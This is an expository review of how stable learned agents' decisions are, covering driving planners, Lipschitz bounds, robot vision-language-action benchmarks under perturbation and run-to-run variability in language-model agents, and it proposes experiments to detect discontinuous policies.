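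Adding a second previous update didn't help. The average collision rate for three-second plans on the turning scenes was 0.39% with no previous updates, 0.32% with one, and 0.35% with two. Song and colleagues suspect that older information adds uncertainty.

In a closed-loop test, the planner actually drives a simulated car, and its mistakes affect what happens next. Song and colleagues used Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes:

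| Underlying planner | Success without MomAD | Success with MomAD | Comfort without | Comfort with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD, with several candidates | 15.91% | 17.44% | 47.2 | 49.3 |
| SparseDrive | 16.71% | 18.11% | 48.6 | 51.2 |

The abstract reports that MomAD improves success by "up to 16.3%" over the original VAD, which proposes only one trajectory and succeeds on 15.00% of routes. The improvement over the version with several candidates is about 10%. In both rows of the table, MomAD completed roughly three more routes out of 220, so the evidence that steadier plans make a car drive better is weak. The gain in comfort is also small, but it is expected from a planner that swerves less.

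### ActWorld-JEPA and the limits of consistency scores

*ActWorld-JEPA* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) builds on MomAD for nuScenes. Its planner predicts how the scene would develop under each candidate trajectory and adjusts the candidate's score accordingly. The adjustment can't exceed a fixed size λ in either direction, so it can never reverse a lead of more than 2λ. This limit protects whichever candidate the underlying planner now prefers, not the trajectory the car is already following, so it isn't a switching margin, although it resembles one.

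The table gives the average distance between old and new planned positions on the full nuScenes test. It includes *MomADv2* (August 2026), the direct successor to MomAD.

| Planner | Over 4 seconds | Over 5 seconds | Over 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 1.33 m | 1.66 m | 1.99 m |
| MomAD | 1.19 m | 1.45 m | 1.61 m |
| MomADv2 | 1.04 m | 1.32 m | 1.61 m |
| ActWorld-JEPA | 1.04 m | 1.31 m | 1.60 m |

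ActWorld-JEPA's plans are 13% more consistent than MomAD's over four seconds but only 1 cm better over six, and they are about as consistent as MomADv2's. These figures are averages, so they may not reveal a few large jumps.

Another benchmark, NAVSIM v2, scores how well successive plans agree, but this score counts for at most an eighth of the weighted part of the total. On the benchmark's standard test, ActWorld-JEPA had the best total in the paper's comparison, 91.6, and scored 85.0 for agreement between plans. MomADv2 scored 91.7 for agreement but only 87.9 in total, while DriveFuture scored 74.8 for agreement and 89.9 in total. A planner can therefore change its plans more than its rivals and still score better on the benchmark's other measures, such as avoiding collisions and keeping to the road.

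One of the main reasons to avoid wavering is that it makes a car hard for other road users to predict. A cyclist who sees a car start to pull out and then stop has to guess what it will do next. Neither nuScenes nor NAVSIM can measure this effect, because their recorded traffic doesn't react to the car. Song, Zhang and colleagues leave tests with reactive traffic to future work.

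## How strongly learned agents react to small changes of input

A learned policy may steer a robot left of a pillar at one moment and right of it the next for any of three reasons. The policy may be discontinuous, so that even the smallest change in input can make the output jump. It may be continuous but so steep that a millimetre of movement shifts the path by half a metre. Or it may choose at random, so that its output varies even when the input stays the same.

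Suppose three policies each choose where to pass the pillar. The jumping policy passes 0.5 m to the left of the pillar's centre if the robot is left of the centre line, and 0.5 m to the right otherwise. The steep policy passes at 0.5 m × tanh(x / 1 mm), where x is the robot's signed distance from the centre line and tanh is a smooth curve that rises from −1 to 1. The random policy chooses left or right with equal probability. The table compares the passing points for two starting positions on opposite sides of the centre line, equally far from it.

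| Distance between starting positions | Jumping policy | Steep policy | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 1.00 m | 1.00 m | 1.00 m in half of all pairs |
| 1 mm | 1.00 m | 0.46 m | 1.00 m in half of all pairs |
| 0.1 mm | 1.00 m | 0.05 m | 1.00 m in half of all pairs |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 m in half of all pairs |

A researcher who moves the robot by 10 mm and runs each position once can't distinguish a policy whose output jumps from one that is steep but continuous, with a Lipschitz constant of 500, or from one that is random. Smaller steps distinguish the jumping policy from the steep one, and repeated runs at the same position show which one is random.

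### Continuous networks and abrupt choices

A standard neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes them through an activation function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. These steps are all continuous, so the network is too. Its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch a difference between inputs, is at most the product of the layers' constants. If each of ten layers can stretch a difference fourfold, the bound is 4¹⁰, or about a million. Continuity alone therefore doesn't ensure that a small change of input has a small effect, though the true constant is often far below the bound.

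When a small change of input makes a learned agent abruptly change its action, the jump usually occurs when the agent picks the option that the network scored highest. The scores of two paths around a parked van change gradually, but the agent's choice flips when one score overtakes the other. A language model that always outputs its most probable token can switch tokens in the same way. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) defines a language model's decision boundary as the set of prompts for which two outputs tie for most probable.

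An agent can instead choose at random, giving each option a probability proportional to exp(λ × score). *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that for λ = 1 these probabilities change at most half as fast as the scores, so the limit for any λ is λ/2. With λ = 4, the largest ratio measured on a policy for balancing a pole was 1.9996, just under the limit of 2. Raising λ, which is equivalent to lowering the "temperature", makes the choice less random but more sensitive to small changes in the scores, so designers can't use this setting to remove both problems. At zero temperature, the choice jumps as soon as a different option scores highest.

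Continuity means little for text because no edit is smaller than one character, so researchers can only ask whether an agent's reaction is out of proportion to the edit. Numbers in a text are an exception, since they can change in small steps. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) varied the size of a later reward that models could choose over an immediate one, and found that some decisions reversed when the later reward changed by one dollar. A choice between two options has to reverse somewhere, so a sharp flip point is not a fault in itself, but flipping back and forth as the reward rose would be.

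### Reinforcement-learning policies

Early studies looked for the most damaging small change. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) altered the images that game-playing policies received, too slightly to interfere with human perception. Performance dropped significantly whatever the game or training method. *Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) found that changing 0.01% of the input could degrade all four policies tested on the game Breakout. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) found that policies trained on such attacks to make them more robust were more sensitive to low-frequency changes, which vary gradually across the image.

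These policies choose among a few joystick moves, so an attacker only has to change the input enough to reverse the order of two moves with nearly equal scores. Ordinary noise of the same size would usually do less harm, because it rarely changes the input in the most harmful direction.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses tests of a simulated running robot whose policy was trained without noise. Random noise in the robot's observations caused large losses of reward at both levels tested. Noise in its actions caused smaller losses, but these grew more between the two levels. Lost reward is an indirect measure of the robot's reaction because it doesn't show how much the robot's actions changed.

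*Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how much the actions themselves change. At every observation the policy meets, the researchers add noise ten times and take half the average squared change in the action. This is a good measure of how sharply the action typically changes, but averaging can hide a few large jumps.

*STA* (2026) studies driving policies that receive one sensor input late. If the policy has a Lipschitz constant L, the delay can shift the action by at most L times the difference between the old and current readings. With L = 3 and a difference of 0.1, the action can shift by at most 0.3. A late camera image is therefore harmless in standing traffic but may not be when a pedestrian steps out. The bound is useful only if L is small, and a policy that picks the top-scoring manoeuvre has no finite L.

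Even when a small change in input only slightly changes a policy's action, the robot's path can end up very different, because each action affects the next observation. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), simulated walking and running robots started from states 0.0001 units apart, and their paths under trained policies diverged exponentially. At a growth rate of 10% per step, a difference of 0.0001 would reach 1 in 97 steps.

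The total reward can be just as sensitive. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows that its Lipschitz constant over T steps is at most

K(gᵀ − 1)/(g − 1),

where K is the sensitivity of the reward at a single step and g is the most that one step can stretch a difference, after discounting later rewards. For g = 1.1 and 100 steps, the bound is about 138,000K. Two runs can therefore end far apart without a discontinuity anywhere, so a search for jumps in a policy should start with single decisions.

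### Robot models on altered tasks

Researchers report the success of most vision-language-action models on LIBERO, the benchmark that includes the LIBERO-Long tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' positions that are too small to see. Several newer benchmarks change the tasks more.

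*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one of seven factors at a time, such as the external camera's position or the arm's starting pose. The benchmark has 10,030 altered tasks, and the official procedure runs each task once, according to *DIVA* (2026). The table gives success rates in per cent for some of the ten models in the original study.

| Model | Unaltered | Camera | Starting pose | Instruction | Lighting | Image noise | Object layout |
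|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

A wrist camera helps because moving the external camera leaves its view unchanged.

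Newer models do better overall but still have some of the same weaknesses. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeds on 87.8% of the altered tasks, including 96.2% of those with a new starting pose, but only 60.9% of those with a moved camera. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) succeeds on 9.8% of tasks with a moved camera. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a third model succeeds on 65.7% of tasks with camera changes, 60.8% of those with new starting poses, and about 95% of those with lighting changes.

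None of these drops in success proves that the agent's actions change discontinuously, because success is a yes-or-no result. If a gripper can be at most 2 cm off and its error grows by 0.5 cm for each degree the camera turns, it always succeeds up to 4 degrees and always fails beyond that, even though its movements change smoothly.

A policy can also fail by reacting too little. When Zhou and colleagues moved the target object, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 collapsed once the shift exceeded 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at shifts of up to about 0.4. The arm reached for where the object had been during training. Its behaviour also hardly changed when the researchers removed the object or replaced the instruction with random letters.

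Fei and colleagues also found that models neglect language. On one of the four groups of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero, and the arm tended to reach for the original object. So the fairly good scores for reworded instructions in the table are partly due to models ignoring the instruction.

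Testing each change at several strengths comes closer to measuring how steeply success falls as the change grows. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 22 kinds of change, each at three strengths, with 200 runs per setting. For motion blur, they smeared the image over 5, 9 or 15 pixels. The table shows how much of its success rate on unchanged inputs each model kept.

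| Model | 5 pixels | 9 pixels | 15 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 60.5% | 28.6% | 2.2% |
| π0.5 | 67.0% | 35.6% | 0.5% |
| TBD-VLA | about 68% | about 68% | about 68% |

The first two models get steadily worse, which looks like a steep response. Adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction had a more sudden effect, cutting OpenVLA-OFT to 0.5% of its clean success and AVA-VLA to 1.6%, while the other five models kept 60% to 73%. But there is nothing between no clause and one clause, so this result doesn't show whether the response is steep or a jump.

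TBD-VLA's flat row is harder to explain, because the model loses a third of its successes at the mildest blur and no more as the blur gets stronger. CogACT shows a similar pattern when readings of the arm's own position are missing or out of date. It kept about 71% of its clean success on average, and did no worse with no readings than when a tenth of them were out of date. If CogACT relied on the readings, its success should fall further without any, and if it didn't, its success should not fall at all. Perhaps something else differed between the clean and altered runs. Running the altered version at zero strength would show whether it did.

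### Language-model agents

Language-model agents vary a good deal between runs even on identical input. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents in twelve set-ups, ten times on each of 500 software problems. With the usual random sampling, two runs of the same model had typically diverged by the fifth token. At temperature zero, where the model should always choose the most probable token, they had typically diverged by the 56th.

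At temperature zero, runs diverge because of rounding. Computers that process many requests in parallel add numbers in varying orders, which changes the last digits of each token's score. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one scores higher. In one pair of runs, the agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its correction in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

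*Chaos in reason* (2026) traced this process inside a model by comparing two copies, one of them slightly disturbed. At first both copies chose the same tokens, and the difference between their internal states sometimes shrank. Once they differed in a single token, they quickly diverged. This is consistent with a network whose internal states change continuously with its input, but whose choice of token can change abruptly.

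In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks and compared the tools they called. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tools scored 0.87 and the details given to each tool scored 0.69. Runs were more often correct when the order was stable, but variation in the details made no clear difference. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

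Newer models are more accurate but not much steadier. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released up to mid-2026 five times on each task, at temperature zero where possible. The models tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Most performed well when tools failed or data fields were renamed, but many succeeded less often when the instructions were reworded.

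To show that an edit matters, researchers have to compare it with harmless edits as well as with repeated runs on the same input. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model changed 14.9% of its answers. This would have looked like evidence of bias if they had not also tried paraphrasing one sentence, which changed 14.1%.

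In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered the requests, procedures, earlier context or tool descriptions given to ten recent models. Average scores fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on professional tasks and from 25.0 to 18.4 on tasks with many software tools. On the professional tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 88.0 to 47.0, a drop far too large to be chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell only from 84.0 to 80.3, which is less than the 4 points one task is worth, since each clean score comes from 25 tasks.

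Rewriting a tool's description did about four times as much damage as adding or removing a tool. A false description causes no error message, so the agent has no reason to doubt it. This failure reflects misplaced trust rather than instability. An agent that changes its plan because a tool reports a different number may be right to do so.

An agent can also change course without much change in its success rate. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) rewrote programs without changing what they do. Most agents solved nearly as many problems as before, but on one benchmark, agents using the more elaborate of two software frameworks spent 8.8% to 12.6% more on the problems they solved. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the option that a web agent had chosen and reran the agent. At the next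 step, the agent chose the same action in both runs only 28% of the time. Some divergence was unavoidable because the removal forced a different first step.

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) comes closest to separating the effect of a change from chance. The experiments fed a small model's output back to it for 30 steps and inserted between 5 and 400 tokens of text along the way. Without inserted text, two runs ended up on different subjects about 35% of the time. With it, the figure rose to at most about 67%, so the text accounted for at most about 32 percentage points. Many of those runs later drifted back. When the loop kept only its last 12,000 characters, even 400 tokens changed its course permanently in only 36% of runs.

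### An experiment that could find a jump

A test for discontinuity has to vary one input in small steps, repeat each setting and compare the change between neighbouring settings with the variation between repeats. At the pillar, it could go as follows:

1. Place the simulated robot at 21 positions, 1 cm apart, from 10 cm left of the centre line to 10 cm right, and keep everything else fixed.
2. Run the policy many times at each position and record where it plans to pass the pillar, not whether it succeeds.
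3. Find the two neighbouring positions whose results differ most, compared with repeats at the same position.
4. Test the point halfway between them, keep the half with the larger change, and repeat. Ten halvings reduce 1 cm to about 0.01 mm.
5. Confirm the result with fresh runs, because the largest of 20 differences will often be partly luck.

If the change in the agent's output shrinks as the two inputs get closer together, the policy is steep. If the change stays at a metre, the policy has either a jump or a slope too steep for any sensor to distinguish from one. No experiment can rule out a very steep slope between inputs that are closer together than its smallest step. Researchers who can read the policy's scores can find a jump caused by a choice more directly, because it occurs exactly where the two best scores cross.

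It helps to test a diffusion policy twice, first with the same starting random numbers in every run and then with new ones each time. In the first test, the output depends only on the input, so any abrupt change comes from the network. The second test measures how the probability of going left changes, which takes more runs. Detecting a change from 40% to 60% with reasonable confidence takes about 100 runs at each position.

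The test should focus on situations where the agent's action is likely to jump. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) estimates Lipschitz constants at the 100 states where the human demonstrators' actions disagreed most. It slightly changes the robot's previous action and uses the simulator to compute what the robot would then see, because editing the observations directly could produce scenes that never occur.

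Each situation also needs its own curve. If 100 situations each jump at a different position, their average is a gentle slope. Kaplanski's gradual rise in switching could therefore be an average of runs that each have a sharp threshold.

To test a language-model agent, researchers could vary a number that a tool returns, such as the waiting time at the east lift, in one-second steps. They would then compare the agent's sequences of tool calls using edit distance. They should also decide beforehand which decisions ought to stay the same, as *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends for changed data. An agent told to take the faster lift should switch once, at the waiting time that makes the two routes equally fast, so switching at several other values would be a fault.

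A test that applies a change at several levels must also vary only the amount of change between them. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) replaces words with synonyms at its lightest level, adds reordering and distracting text at the next, and adds paraphrases at the heaviest. A sudden drop in performance between two levels could therefore come from the new type of edit rather than from the larger amount of change.

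### Smoother policies and their price

Designers can limit a network's Lipschitz constant directly. If no layer can enlarge the difference between two inputs, neither can the whole network. They can also penalise large changes in output for small changes in input during training. According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), earlier work on humanoid robots used such limits mainly to stop shaking, and typically applied the same limit in every direction. A uniform limit is too crude because a robot should ignore flicker in its camera but respond strongly when its foot slips.

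Another type of penalty applies to differences between successive actions. *Motion-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Object Localization* (2026) says that one such method, CAPS, makes training steadier and improves transfer from simulation to real robots, but that too much smoothing consistently limits what a policy can do. For instance, an emergency stop is a large change from one action to the next, so the penalty discourages it.

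*Revisiting Temporal Regularization* found that penalizing changes in action over time can also make a policy less sensitive to noise, often about as much as penalties designed for that purpose. Its explanation is that similar states tend to lead to the same next states, so keeping each action close to the next one also keeps the actions in similar states close to each other. The effect may weaken where similar states lead to different futures, as they do on either side of the pillar.

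Averaging needs no retraining. The agent makes several noisy copies of its observation, runs the policy on each and averages the actions. With 100 copies, this takes 100 times the computation. Some agents average their recent actions instead, which takes less computation but slows their response. In *Diffeomorphic Hidden-State Steering* (2026), a method that adjusts the network's internal state raised success under noisy observations by 3.7 to 12.0 percentage points on four tasks. On two of the tasks, it did best without averaging actions.

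*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) reports that training language-model agents on a measure of consistency significantly reduced the variation between runs. Lower variation does not necessarily mean that an agent's results are correct.

All these methods cause trouble where the right behaviour has to change abruptly. Suppose the robot hits the pillar if it tries to pass within 0.4 m of the pillar's centre. A policy with Lipschitz constant L needs a band of starting positions at least 0.8/L metres wide to move its passing point from 0.4 m on the left to 0.4 m on the right, and it plans a collision from anywhere in that band. The band is at least 8 cm wide if L is 10, and can be as narrow as 1.6 mm if L is 500. But with L at 500, an error of a few millimetres in the measured position can send the robot to the other side.

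Averaging over noisy inputs has the same effect. If the noise shifts the measured position by up to 5 cm either way, averaging turns the jumping policy into a straight slope with a constant of 10, and the robot again heads for the pillar from any position in an 8 cm band. Taking a majority vote among the noisy copies of the input avoids the collision but brings back the jump.

Smoothing the scores is therefore better than smoothing the actions. A network can score "pass on the left" and "pass on the right" so that both scores change gradually with the robot's position, and a switching margin can then keep noise from reversing the choice.
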